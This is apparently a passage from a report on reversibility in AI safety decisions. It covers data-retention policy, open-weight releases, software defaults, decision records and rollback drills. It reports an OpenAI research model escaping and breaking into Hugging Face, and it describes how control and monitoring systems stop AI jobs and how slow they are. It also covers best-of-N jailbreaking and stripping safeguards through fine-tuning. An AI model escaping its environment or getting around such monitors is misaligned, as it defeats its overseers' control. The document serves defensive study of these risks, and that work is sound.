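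OpenAI tightened its controls after the July break-in. It paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked whether each workload could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August, a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which was sensible, since a general freeze would also have delayed research on preventing another incident.

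The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, the first time it had paused any part of AI development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). The new controls didn't prevent another escape. OpenAI disclosed it in late September and paused training again, Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'*.

The companies would not have saved all of these costs by starting with narrow access, because strict controls have costs from the first day and some of the work responded to abilities that earlier models lacked. But OpenAI's experience fits the earlier formula for reversal cost, in which the work grows with the number of dependents. Blocking internet access for a new cluster means changing one setting, while on a cluster that already runs hundreds of different jobs, somebody also has to find out which jobs will stop working and rebuild those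 that should continue.

### Publishing weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, an update to the hosted model GPT-4o was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. In August, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which users now download more than 3 million times a month. If somebody found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a better version, but it couldn't make anyone stop using the old one.

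Theft of model weights is as permanent as publishing them. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that a developer can't shut down systems that others build on its weights, whether it published the weights or they leaked. A thief may also keep the copy secret, so the developer may not know it has lost control.

There are still good reasons to publish weights. Some research on how models work needs direct access to their internal numbers, which hosted services seldom provide. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that published models lower the barriers for new competitors, let organisations keep sensitive data on their own computers and reduce dependence on a few suppliers.

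Hugging Face benefited from this independence in July. Its investigators first tried hosted models, but the safeguards couldn't distinguish them from attackers, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a DeepLearning.AI article. They then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, on their own hardware and reconstructed about 17,600 logged events without sending the stolen credentials in those logs outside the company's systems. An organisation with its own copy of a model would also have avoided an interruption like the one in June. Irreversibility is part of the benefit for such users, because no supplier can take the model away.

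A company that hosts a model can inspect the examples customers submit for *fine-tuning* (further training), ban an account or close the service, but it can do none of this for a model running on somebody else's computer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting weights misses the real weakness. Researchers have also removed safeguards from hosted models, using the companies' own fine-tuning services. This is a good argument for controlling those services, but it doesn't make releasing a model's weights equivalent to hosting it.

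Safeguards have not so far reliably survived further training by people who want to remove them, which weakens the argument for publication. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called protections for open-weight models immature and said that modest further training could reverse them. A more promising method removes dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with text about biological hazards. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the filtered model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the material later as models with safeguards added after training.

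It is unclear how much of that advantage will last. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same models and found that the advantage could disappear under different test conditions. Filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies in a prompt. Until stronger evidence appears, a developer should decide whether to publish a model based on what a skilled attacker could do with it after removing its safeguards.

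Tse and colleagues point out that a model adds little risk if it only repeats abilities people can already get cheaply elsewhere. They also warn that small increases in risk can add up, even if each release looks acceptable by itself. A developer therefore needs to compare a new model with what was available a year or two ago as well as with last month's releases.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release gives a developer time to learn before making an irreversible choice. The developer might first offer a hosted model to a few testers, then to the public, and publish the weights only if no serious problem appears.

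In August 2026, Z.ai said it would delay publishing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first while the company tested and strengthened its controls. Tse and colleagues present this as a good example of staged release, though Z.ai helped write their framework and has an interest in being portrayed well.

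Two weeks is enough to repeat known tests and fix obvious faults, but probably too short to discover unexpected misuse. By the calculation used earlier for retention windows, a problem that takes an average of 40 days to find has about a 30% chance of being found within 14 days, and one that takes an average of 120 days has an 11% chance. A small group of testers may take longer than the public to find a problem, so the length of a stage should depend partly on how many people use the model and how varied their work is.

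Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos in stages and never delivered the weights to users. Mythos Preview went to selected organisations in April. In June, the company released Fable 5 to the public with more safeguards and kept Mythos 5 for selected partners. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes how Mythos returned first to more than 100 US companies and agencies after the government's suspension. Fable then returned to everyone.

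Anthropic could widen or withdraw access at each of these stages, whereas Z.ai lost that ability when it published its model's weights. But hosted access lets the supplier or a government decide who may use the model. Researchers who need the weights still lack them, and defenders outside the chosen group may have to wait while attackers find other tools. A company that stages access should publish its conditions for moving to the next stage, so that a temporary restriction doesn't continue just because nobody has reviewed it.

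### Quarantine after an incident

OpenAI "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the internal research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in instead of deleting it, according to a July 28 update (OpenAI, 2026). This took the model out of ordinary use but preserved evidence that deletion would have destroyed. Investigators may later want to rerun the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, or check whether a new monitor would have caught it.

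Quarantine works only if it covers every copy. OpenAI shut down workloads involving the model's family and locked the weights by July 23, but six days later it found and shut down another checkpoint that was still receiving a little traffic. It also stopped training and running models derived from the original, moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed available copies from their original research locations and began replacing the encryption keys. A company can contain a model faster if it already keeps a list of where each checkpoint is and which models came from it.

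A quarantined model can still be stolen or restarted by mistake, so somebody has to justify keeping it. One sensible arrangement requires two people from different teams to unlock it, lets it run only in an isolated environment, and sets a date to review whether investigators still need it. If they don't, the company can delete the model by destroying every copy of its decryption keys, provided that no unencrypted copy of the model remains.

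## Shipped defaults and promises to customers

An administrator who grants access usually knows who received it, but a company that sets a default may not know who depends on it, because the default also applies to people who never chose a setting. Although the company can often change the default by editing one line of code, its customers may then have to rewrite programs, repeat security reviews or amend contracts.

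### Why defaults last

Few people change their settings. The usability researcher Jared Spool wrote in 2011 that his team had asked users of Microsoft Word to send in their settings file, and fewer than 5% had changed anything. Word could save documents automatically, but this feature was off by default, and users assumed that Microsoft had a reason. A member of the development team told Spool that it was actually off because a programmer had filled the settings file with zeros, and zero meant "off".

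Economists have measured the same effect more carefully than that informal survey did. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large US company that in 1998 began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan unless they opted out. Of the employees hired under the new rule, 86% took part, compared with 49% of similar employees hired the year before. Many also kept both the default savings rate and the default fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen.

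Developers probably change more settings than Word users do, but a safeguard that is off by default will still miss many of the customers who need it. If 20% of customers change the setting, the safeguard protects at most 20% of customers when it is off by default and at least 80% when it is on by default.

Reliance on a default is also hard to see. Developers who are happy with the default have no reason to mention the setting in their code, so an engineer who searches customers' requests for its name will find only those who chose a value explicitly, and a new default won't affect them. The customers it will affect left the setting out. Some never thought about it, while others read the documentation and chose to rely on the default, but their requests look the same.

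Sales contracts also add promises. A bank that buys an AI service may tell its customers which companies handle their data, and those customers may tell their own customers. When the AI company changes where it stores data, each of these firms may have to amend a document.

### A default that was easy to restore

In April 2025, OpenAI took only days to withdraw a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. The company finished releasing the update to ChatGPT, where GPT-4o was then the default model, on Friday, April 25, and by its own account could see the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the model's system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

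OpenAI still had the old version and ran the model on its own computers, and hardly anyone had built on behaviour that was three days old. It also noticed the problem quickly, although its checks before release had failed to catch it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to good test results and positive reactions from trial users.

The same model was much harder to remove after people had used it for over a year. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That was still several hundred thousand people, because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users.

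### Three defaults in machine-learning software

OpenAI could restore GPT-4o for everyone at once. Developers of software that other people install can't update every copy at once, which makes it much harder for them to tighten a default, as three examples from machine learning show.

PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, opens saved models with the function `torch.load`. The function relied on a Python file format that can hold instructions as well as data, so opening a stranger's model file could run the stranger's code. In October 2022, version 1.13 added a safe mode that accepts only the model's numbers and a short list of harmless data types, but left it off by default. Version 2.4, in July 2024, began warning users who had not chosen a mode. Version 2.6 turned the safe mode on by default in January 2025, 27 months after it became available.

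The change broke programs that had saved more than numbers. For example, model files from Ultralytics, which makes popular software for recognising objects in images, contained whole program objects, so older releases of the software could no longer open their own models under the new default. Developers could follow PyTorch's error message and either approve a particular data type or turn off the safe mode for a file from a trusted source. Later PyTorch releases have kept the strict default and both workarounds.

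Some developers avoided the breakage by staying on an older version of PyTorch. In April 2025, PyTorch's maintainers disclosed that a malicious file could defeat even the safe mode in version 2.5.1 and earlier. The fix was in version 2.6, the same release that introduced the new default, so developers who had stayed on an older version didn't have it.

Ray, a system that spreads machine-learning work over many computers, shipped without *authentication*, a check of who is sending a command. Its developers expected people to run it only inside a protected network. In November 2023, Anyscale, the company behind Ray, defended this as a long-standing design decision but said it planned to offer authentication in a future version. In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been taking over Ray systems reachable from the internet for about seven months. In November 2025,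 Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray systems reachable from the internet.

Anyscale added authentication that same month in version 2.52, two years after saying it would. It was off by default, though the documentation said a later release would turn it on. Anyscale's original position was defensible for teams that follow the instructions, since a password adds little inside a well-protected network. But the default mattered most to people who had not read the instructions, who were also the least likely to turn on authentication themselves.

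The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Anthropic published it in November 2024 without a common method of authorization, which determines what a connected program may do. This mattered less for the many early servers that ran on the user's own computer. A revision in March 2025 added a method for servers reached over the web, based on the OAuth standard. Developers objected that it expected each tool server to issue its own access credentials, when large companies already had central systems for that. A second revision in June separated running a tool server from issuing credentials, so anyone who had built the March version had to redo some of their work.

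Authorization was still optional in the November 2025 revision of the MCP standard. That July, the security company Knostic had found 1,862 MCP servers on the public internet. It checked 119 of them by hand, and all of them listed their tools to visitors who had not identified themselves. These results are weak evidence about servers inside company networks, but they suggest that adding an optional safeguard to a standard does not bring existing servers up to date.

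PyTorch had an easier task than Ray or MCP because a developer whose program breaks can fix it alone, usually by changing a line or two. Ray's authentication requires every program that sends commands to a cluster to have the right token, and MCP needs the client and the server to support the same method, though different organisations often run them. The number of parties that have to change together is therefore worth including in the estimate of reversal cost, along with the number of dependents.

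### The dispute over 30-day retention

Zero data retention, which Anthropic's *API and data retention* now calls "Legacy" zero data retention, is the clearest recent case of a promise that became hard to change. Under this arrangement, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers but not the text, according to its privacy help pages. Its staff could therefore learn that a classifier had flagged a request, but they couldn't normally read it alongside the requests around it.

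That is a serious limitation if an attack consists of many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, describes the same problem in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Her example is a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either question could come from an honest researcher, but together they may point to an attack.

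According to Anthropic's safety roadmap, staff sent the leadership a report on March 29, 2026, about how different retention policies could improve the company's safeguards. On June 9, the day it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for both models on every platform that offered them. This changed nothing for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The rule affected organisations that had negotiated zero data retention. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned them that it overrode those agreements for any traffic to the new models, with no way to opt out.

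Parts of the rule were easy to reverse. A customer could turn on retention for one workspace, a separate area within its account, and keep zero retention in the others. If a workspace without retention sent a request to Fable 5, the system returned an error instead of quietly storing data. Anthropic's staff could not read the stored conversations by default, and when a reviewer opened a flagged one, the system recorded it in a log that reviewers could not alter. Anthropic deleted conversations after 30 days unless its systems had flagged them or the law required the company to keep them.

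Many customers objected anyway. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that they generally understood the safety argument but found the rule difficult to work with, especially in regulated industries. To add a company that holds sensitive data, they had to notify all of their own customers and update contracts. Rules also limited who could see some information, such as privileged legal material or reports on drug safety, so even a careful reviewer at Anthropic was a problem. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models.

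Anthropic had predicted in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

OpenAI did not follow, and on August 19 its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI agreed that automated checks had to examine several interactions together, but argued that its staff did not need access to the text. It also stressed that customers must be able to predict how a supplier will treat their data. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft was among the early testers.

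On September 1, twelve weeks after its 30-day retention rule took effect, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), designed with more than 100 customers. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. The 30-day default still applied to everyone without the exemption, despite Willing's headline that Anthropic was dropping its retention requirement. Anthropic applied the same default to Fable 5.2 when it released the model in November.

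### How the two systems work

Both systems separate the monitor's access to the text from the provider's possession of it. EFS works roughly as follows when a customer uses all of its options:

1. The customer sends a request, and the usual real-time classifiers check it.
2. The system places the request and the answer in cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's own key.
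3. Automated monitors read a rolling window of this traffic. They look for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that somebody has stolen a login.
4. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses.
5. The customer's security team collects the case and compares it with the stored text. No Anthropic employee reviews it.

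When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed version, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data stays in the provider's environment (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay for the storage.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also reads related interactions from storage the customer controls. A second version keeps the text on OpenAI's computers, encrypted with a key only the customer holds. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who disagrees can show OpenAI the relevant text.

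The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, interviewed for CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), described the difference between the companies in August as a disagreement about who should hold the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic largely adopted OpenAI's position. That is fairly good evidence that a provider can monitor across requests without keeping the text, though it doesn't show that the new systems catch as much misuse.

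A provider whose staff can't read flagged text loses some of the benefit of human review, which Anthropic says helps confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. A bank's security team can do this review well when an employee misuses the model or a thief uses a stolen login. But if the customer is the attacker, the report goes to the attacker, who also controls the stored evidence. The provider then needs some signal of its own, which OpenAI's design includes, and it should be able to stop serving a customer whose storage has stopped working. Attacks spread over several customers are also harder to piece together if each customer holds a different part of the text.

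Outsiders also have to take a lot on trust. Gogia thought OpenAI's design was entirely feasible but that verifying it would be the hard part. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates matter because a customer who checks the monitoring program in September knows little about the version that runs in December.

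### What had arrived by December

Both companies had delivered working systems by December 2026. OpenAI began introducing Private Safety Processing on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a blog post by the consultancy Convective. OpenAI's documentation says the system is now available to customers who are approved for zero data retention and set up their own storage. It also refers to the technical white paper OpenAI had promised.

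EFS took a little longer. On November 23, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Two days later, Pogorelec described the system as a public beta. It covered Anthropic's, Amazon's and Google's platforms. Anthropic had also announced support for Microsoft Foundry in September, but this was not yet available.

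Customers who switch to EFS lose some functions. According to Anthropic's documentation, the service for submitting large batches of requests doesn't accept new batches under EFS, and Anthropic's hosted agents don't run. If a customer uses its own encryption key, the strongest models' answers are no longer guaranteed to follow a fixed format that another program can read. A company whose software depends on any of these functions has to change that software before switching.

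The two companies' policies also look more alike in the fine print than in their announcements. OpenAI keeps logs of ordinary API traffic for up to 30 days by default, and customers need its approval for zero data retention. It may withdraw that option for particular models and customers after written notice, and then store their text in encrypted logs on its own systems. Its staff may also read text that its classifiers have flagged if OpenAI considers this necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Anthropic's documentation says that it may keep flagged conversations for up to two years even under zero data retention. A customer moving to EFS should ask whether that exception still applies, because the announcement suggested that the customer would hold the data.

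The table shows how far each step in Anthropic's policy could be reversed.

| Step | What somebody could undo | What nobody could restore |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day retention for new models, June 9 | Anthropic could change the rule, and most stored text expired after 30 days | Months in which some customers kept away from the models |
| Temporary exemption, September 1 | Anthropic could modify or withdraw it | The text of exempt requests |
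| Storage controlled by customers, late November | A customer could return to 30-day retention at Anthropic | Text from before the switch that nobody kept, and anything the customer later deletes |

The exemption's most lasting effect was on evidence. A customer who used it from September 1 until November 23 went 83 days without any stored text at Anthropic. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic would have had only the last 30 days of text on November 23, which is often too short, judging by the earlier calculation of retention windows. But throughout the 83 days, monitors could have compared each request with the previous month's. Starting EFS in November couldn't recover those comparisons. Anthropic still ran its real-time classifiers on exempt traffic, so it kept some protection but lost the ability to connect requests.

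An exempt customer could have kept its own copies, and a careful one probably did, but these would cover only requests from the customer's own software. A thief with the customer's credentials can send requests straight to Anthropic, and the customer's log won't contain them. Anthropic gave stolen credentials as one of its reasons for retention, so the customer's copies would lack some of the evidence Anthropic wanted to keep.

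The exemption may still have been a reasonable choice. Customers who refused the 30-day rule could use older Claude models, which kept zero data retention, or go to another supplier. Strict retention also produces no evidence if customers avoid the model it covers, though older models could presumably do less harm. The stronger criticism is that Anthropic imposed the rule in June but did not announce a version that banks could accept until September. If it had shown the same customers its plans in the spring, it might not have needed an exemption, or at least not one that lasted nearly three months.

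### How to change a default

A team that wants to tighten a default should start with new customers, who haven't built anything that relies on the old one. For example, a provider that wants to require the safety identifier, an optional label that traces misuse to one user, can require it from every new account immediately without breaking existing programs. This also keeps more accounts from coming to depend on the old default while the team deals with the existing accounts. Anthropic did something similar by applying its retention rule only to new models.

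Next, the team measures who still relies on the old behaviour. A provider with 5,000 accounts might find that 3,200 send no identifier, but that 2,400 of those have sent no requests for three months. Of the remaining 800, 40 might send 90% of the unlabelled requests. Engineers can call those 40 and write to the other 760. The team should count customers as well as requests, because a hospital that sends 50 requests a day may have more trouble with the change than a games company that sends a million.

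Warnings work best where the person who has to make the change will see them. An email may go to whoever signed the contract instead. PyTorch put its warning in the output of affected programs about six months before it changed the default. Many programs still broke when the change came in January 2025, so a team should check whether fewer users depend on the old behavior after a warning. If the number doesn't fall, the team can find the remaining users with a planned interruption, as Google did with Chubby, provided that no customer is running anything critical at the time.

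Advance notice also has a drawback for safety mechanisms, because attackers learn how long the old default will last. If the default is causing serious harm now, the company should change it first and apologise afterwards, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. For most changes, though, attackers gain little from a few months' notice, since they can already exploit the weakness.

Some customers will need more time, and the company can give them an exception with an end date. Each exception needs a named customer, a reason and other protections that stay on while it lasts. Anthropic kept its classifiers running during its exemption and reserved the right to withdraw the exemption. It publicly described the exemption as lasting "a limited time" until EFS was ready, which tied the end to an engineering project that could have run late. A fixed date that the company can extend is better, because somebody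 then has to decide to continue the exception.

PyTorch's exception has no end date, which seems fine because a developer who turns off the safe mode mostly puts their own computer at risk. But an exemption from misuse monitoring endangers other people, and an exception should be shorter the more it endangers people who didn't ask for it.

After the change, the team should keep the old behaviour available behind a switch for a few weeks in case they overlooked something important that depends on it. They should then remove the switch, or the old default will remain as an option that nobody tests.

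Promises need the same care before anyone signs them. A clause about data storage is safer if it names the models it covers, states how much notice the company must give before changing it, and lets the customer leave without penalty if it changes. A sales team might prefer "we will never store your data", which leaves no room for a later change. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention after written notice. Such a clause weakens the promise, and some customers will refuse it or ask for a lower price. But those who accept can plan for a change, and the company can tighten a safeguard later without breaking its word.

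## Writing the decision down and rehearsing its reversal

A company that tightens a default in stages needs to know, months later, why the old default existed and when it was supposed to be removed, but the engineer who knew may have left by then. A *decision record* is a short, dated document that states a design decision, its context, the alternatives and the consequences, so that later engineers don't have to guess.

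The software architect Michael Nygard proposed the usual format for recording design decisions in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). He was concerned that newcomers who don't know the reasons for a puzzling old decision can only accept or change it blindly. Safeguards are especially vulnerable to blind changes, because one that works well can look as if it does nothing.

Nygard's record has five parts:

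- **Title:** a number, which the team never reuses, and a short noun phrase.
- **Status:** "proposed", "accepted" or, later, "superseded".
- **Context:** the facts and pressures behind the decision, in neutral language.
- **Decision:** full sentences that begin "We will".
- **Consequences:** everything the team expects to follow, including the drawbacks.

The record is one or two pages long and is stored alongside the code. When a team reverses a decision, it keeps the old record, marks it as superseded and links it to the new one. *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, adds that nobody should reopen or change a record once the team has accepted it. This rule is worth enforcing strictly for safety decisions, because investigators need to know what the company believed at launch, and an edited record would show only its current beliefs.

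### Do decision records improve decisions?

Nygard's own evidence was slight. Over a few months, six to ten developers had worked on projects that kept decision records, and all of them liked the context the records gave them.

Keeling and Runde give a much fuller account of their team of nine, which built part of IBM's Watson Discovery search service. In two years the team wrote over 80 decision records, each taking perhaps ten minutes once the team had made the decision. A developer who joined for a few months read the records for one component after lunch and was writing code for it the next morning. Another record described a technology change the team had rejected. When the requirements changed, the team went back to that record, accepted the technology change and started work without trouble. Still, only about half the team wrote records regularly.

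The team's most troublesome service had two records, while services of the same age with far fewer problems had nearly a dozen. This is weak evidence that the records helped, because developers who think a design through probably also write more down, and the two authors were among the people promoting the practice.

In a 2023 study, Georg Buchgeher and colleagues searched GitHub for decision records and found that adoption among open-source projects was low, though rising. About half of the projects with any records had only one to five, which suggests that many teams try the practice and drop it.

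The most direct evidence for writing decisions down comes from a 2006 experiment by Davide Falessi, Giovanni Cantone and Martin Becker. Fifty master's students had to make design decisions after the requirements changed. Those who could read the documented reasons for earlier decisions made better ones, with no loss of efficiency. The documents didn't follow Nygard's later format, and the participants were students doing an exercise rather than engineers working to a deadline. But a safety team would also use its records to revise earlier decisions, so the result is a fairly good reason to spend ten minutes writing a record.

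### The fields a safety decision needs

ozimmer.ch's *The Markdown ADR (MADR) Template Explained and Distilled* (2022) describes a popular template that extends Nygard's format, and the article on Fowler's site recommends also listing serious alternatives and stating how confident the team is. The record of a safety decision needs several more fields, most of which come from the sorting questions.

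| Added field | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Later tightening | How hard it would be to make the mechanism stricter than this record says |
| Later loosening | How hard it would be to restore the mechanism after making it less strict |
| Source of irreversibility | Uncaptured information, released information, trained behaviour, dependents or a promise |
| Last date for cheap reversal | The date, or number of dependents, after which reversal takes much more work |
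| Trigger | An observation that would prompt a reversal, and who or what watches for it |
| Who may order a reversal | A role that somebody fills at every hour |
| Who must agree to a loosening | At least one person who gains nothing from it |

The last two fields are meant to make tightening a safeguard easier than loosening it. One engineer should be able to tighten a failing safeguard at any hour, while a loosening can usually wait until two people have read the proposal. The drawback is that an engineer acting alone can also cut off a hospital by mistake. A sensible compromise is to let the engineer act at once and require a second person to review the change the next working day.

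### A worked record

Merrow, a hypothetical payroll software company, is about to let AI agents work on its code and has to decide which fields to log.

> **14. Log fields for coding agents**
>
> **Status.** Accepted 2 March 2026. Superseded by record 23 on 1 June 2026.
>
> **Context.** Agents start work on 9 March. We expect 2,000 sessions a day with 150 tool calls each, which makes 300,000 calls a day. In a sample of 400 tool results, 60 (15%) were longer than 4 kilobytes, and in 6 of those our filter missed customer data after the first 4 kilobytes. At that rate, logging full results would store such data from about 4,500 results a day.
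>
> **Decision.** For every tool call we will log the time, session, parent agent, model version, active safeguards, command and first 4 kilobytes of the result. We will keep these records for 90 days.
>
> **Alternatives.** Logging commands without results would hide what an agent had read. Logging full results in plain text would expose too much payroll data. Encrypting full results in a separate store would take 15 engineer-days, and only one engineer is free before launch.
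>
> **Consequences.** We will lose the end of about 45,000 results a day, so an investigator may be unable to tell what an agent learned from a long file.
>
> **Confidence.** We are 60% confident that this limit will still suit us in a year.
>
> **Later tightening.** The decision is reversible for new sessions, because the limit is a setting, but irreversible for past ones.
>
> **Later loosening.** If we log less, we can later restore the setting but not recover what we didn't log.
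>
> **Source of irreversibility.** We cannot recover information we did not capture.
>
> **Last date for easy reversal.** 1 May, when two alert programs start reading this log.
>
> **Trigger.** More than 25% of results exceed the limit in any week, or an investigation needs text that we cut. The monitoring lead checks the percentage every Monday.
>
> **Who may order a reversal.** The security engineer on call may order one and must tell the privacy officer the same day.
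>
> **Who must agree to a loosening.** The head of security and the head of internal audit must both agree.

Three months later, Merrow replaces the decision.

> **23. Full tool results for coding agents**
>
> **Status.** This record was accepted on 1 June 2026 and supersedes record 14.
>
> **Context.** On 11 May we switched to a newer model, which tends to read whole files. By 17 May, 27% of results exceeded the log's 4-kilobyte limit. Nobody noticed, because the monitoring lead was on leave on Monday 18 May and nobody else ran the check. On 28 May an agent damaged a deployment script. Investigators needed 212 tool results, but we had cut 31 of them, and they could not tell whether the agent had read the warning in the script's documentation. On 29 May the engineer on call raised the limit to 1 megabyte, which took 12 minutes.
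>
> **Decision.** From 15 June we will also store each full result in encrypted form for 30 days. Two people must approve each request to read one. The ordinary log will return to its 4-kilobyte limit and still keep entries for 90 days.
>
> **Alternatives.** Keeping the 1-megabyte limit would leave payroll data in a log that 40 people can read. Keeping full results for 90 days would help with slow investigations, but the privacy officer wants evidence that we need it.
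>
> **Consequences.** The work will take 19 engineer-days: 15 for the encrypted store and 4 to adapt the alert programs. We will move long results from 29 May to 15 June into the new store and delete the plain copies. We cannot recover text that we cut before 29 May.
>
> **Confidence.** We are 75% confident that 30 days will be enough for the next year.
>
> **Later tightening.** We can extend retention for results that still exist, because the retention window is a setting. We cannot recover results once we destroy their keys.
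>
> **Later loosening.** If we remove the store, we can restore it later, but not the results from the time without it.
>
> **Source of irreversibility.** The sources are uncaptured information, deleted information and two dependents.
>
> **Last date for easy reversal.** We will destroy the first keys on 28 June.
>
> **Trigger.** We will reconsider if even one investigator requests a full result that has expired. The store alerts the engineer on call when this happens.
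>
> **Who may order a reversal.** The security engineer on call may order one, and tells the privacy officer the same day.
>
> **Who must agree to a loosening.** The head of security and the head of internal audit must both agree.

Missing the date for easy reversal added only four engineer-days of work. The loss of evidence was more serious, because Merrow discarded the ends of its longest results for 81 days. The first record treated the encrypted store as a single 15-day job, but only capturing the results had a deadline. Merrow could probably have written encrypted results to storage from 9 March and built the tools for reading them later.

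Although logging more counts as "tightening" the safety mechanism in this example, it also weakens the privacy of the people in the payroll data. The privacy officer therefore hears about it the same day.

### Testing a claim of reversibility

According to Record 14, an engineer can raise the limit by changing one setting. A team can test such a claim before relying on it.

In a *staged rollout*, the team first sends a small share of the traffic to the new version, then returns that share to the old version before going further. Small stages can miss rare faults. If Merrow tries a change for a day on 1% of its 300,000 daily calls and sees no failures in those 3,000 calls, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 divided by 3,000, or 0.1%, by a common rule of thumb. At that rate, there would be 300 failures a day across all calls.

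A feature flag lets a team reverse a decision quickly, but only if the code behind the old setting still works. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital reused a flag that had once switched on a function the firm no longer used. The new code reached only seven of eight servers, so on the eighth the flag started the old function, which sent large numbers of unwanted orders. Engineers then removed the new code from the other seven, which started the old function there too. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A rehearsal with old code on some servers and new code on others might well have revealed the problem.

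A *timed rollback drill* tests the people as well as the software:

1. Somebody who didn't write the record receives it along with an invented alert. The clock starts with the alert.
2. That person finds someone with the authority to order the reversal.
3. They reverse the change on a small share of real traffic, or on a recent copy of the system.
4. A second person runs a test, chosen beforehand, to confirm that the earlier state is back. The clock stops when the test passes.

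Suppose the person takes 6 minutes to understand the alert, 47 to find someone with authority, 4 to change the setting and 13 to check the result. The reversal then takes 70 minutes, during which Merrow's agents would make about 14,600 tool calls. Faster software could save at most 4 of those minutes, while a second person on call might save 40. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger in stopping an AI agent, where staff correctly see that they must intervene but approval takes so long that the order comes too late.

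OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. After a monitor or a person marks a job for stopping, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission at its next request for output and refuses. The delay comes from a cache that stores earlier permissions for a short time, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the system refuses all requests it covers until the service is back.

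That is a strong design, and 35 seconds is quick, but that time is measured from the decision to stop the job, and noticing the problem may take much longer. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* reports that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents delivered its reviews about 30 minutes after the fact. If that delay still applied, stopping the job would take up only about 2% of the total response time. Stopping a job also doesn't reverse what it has already done, so a company that can stop jobs quickly still needs drills for repairing the damage.

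### What drills miss

A rollback drill on launch day is too easy, because the new version has hardly written any data. The team should repeat the drill on data the new version has written in normal use, in case a changed file format prevents a rollback.

Teams also lose expertise. The engineer who built the old monitor can probably restore it from memory, so a drill led by that engineer shows little about whether others could restore it after the engineer leaves. The newest member of the team is a better choice to lead the drill, even though the first attempt will go badly.

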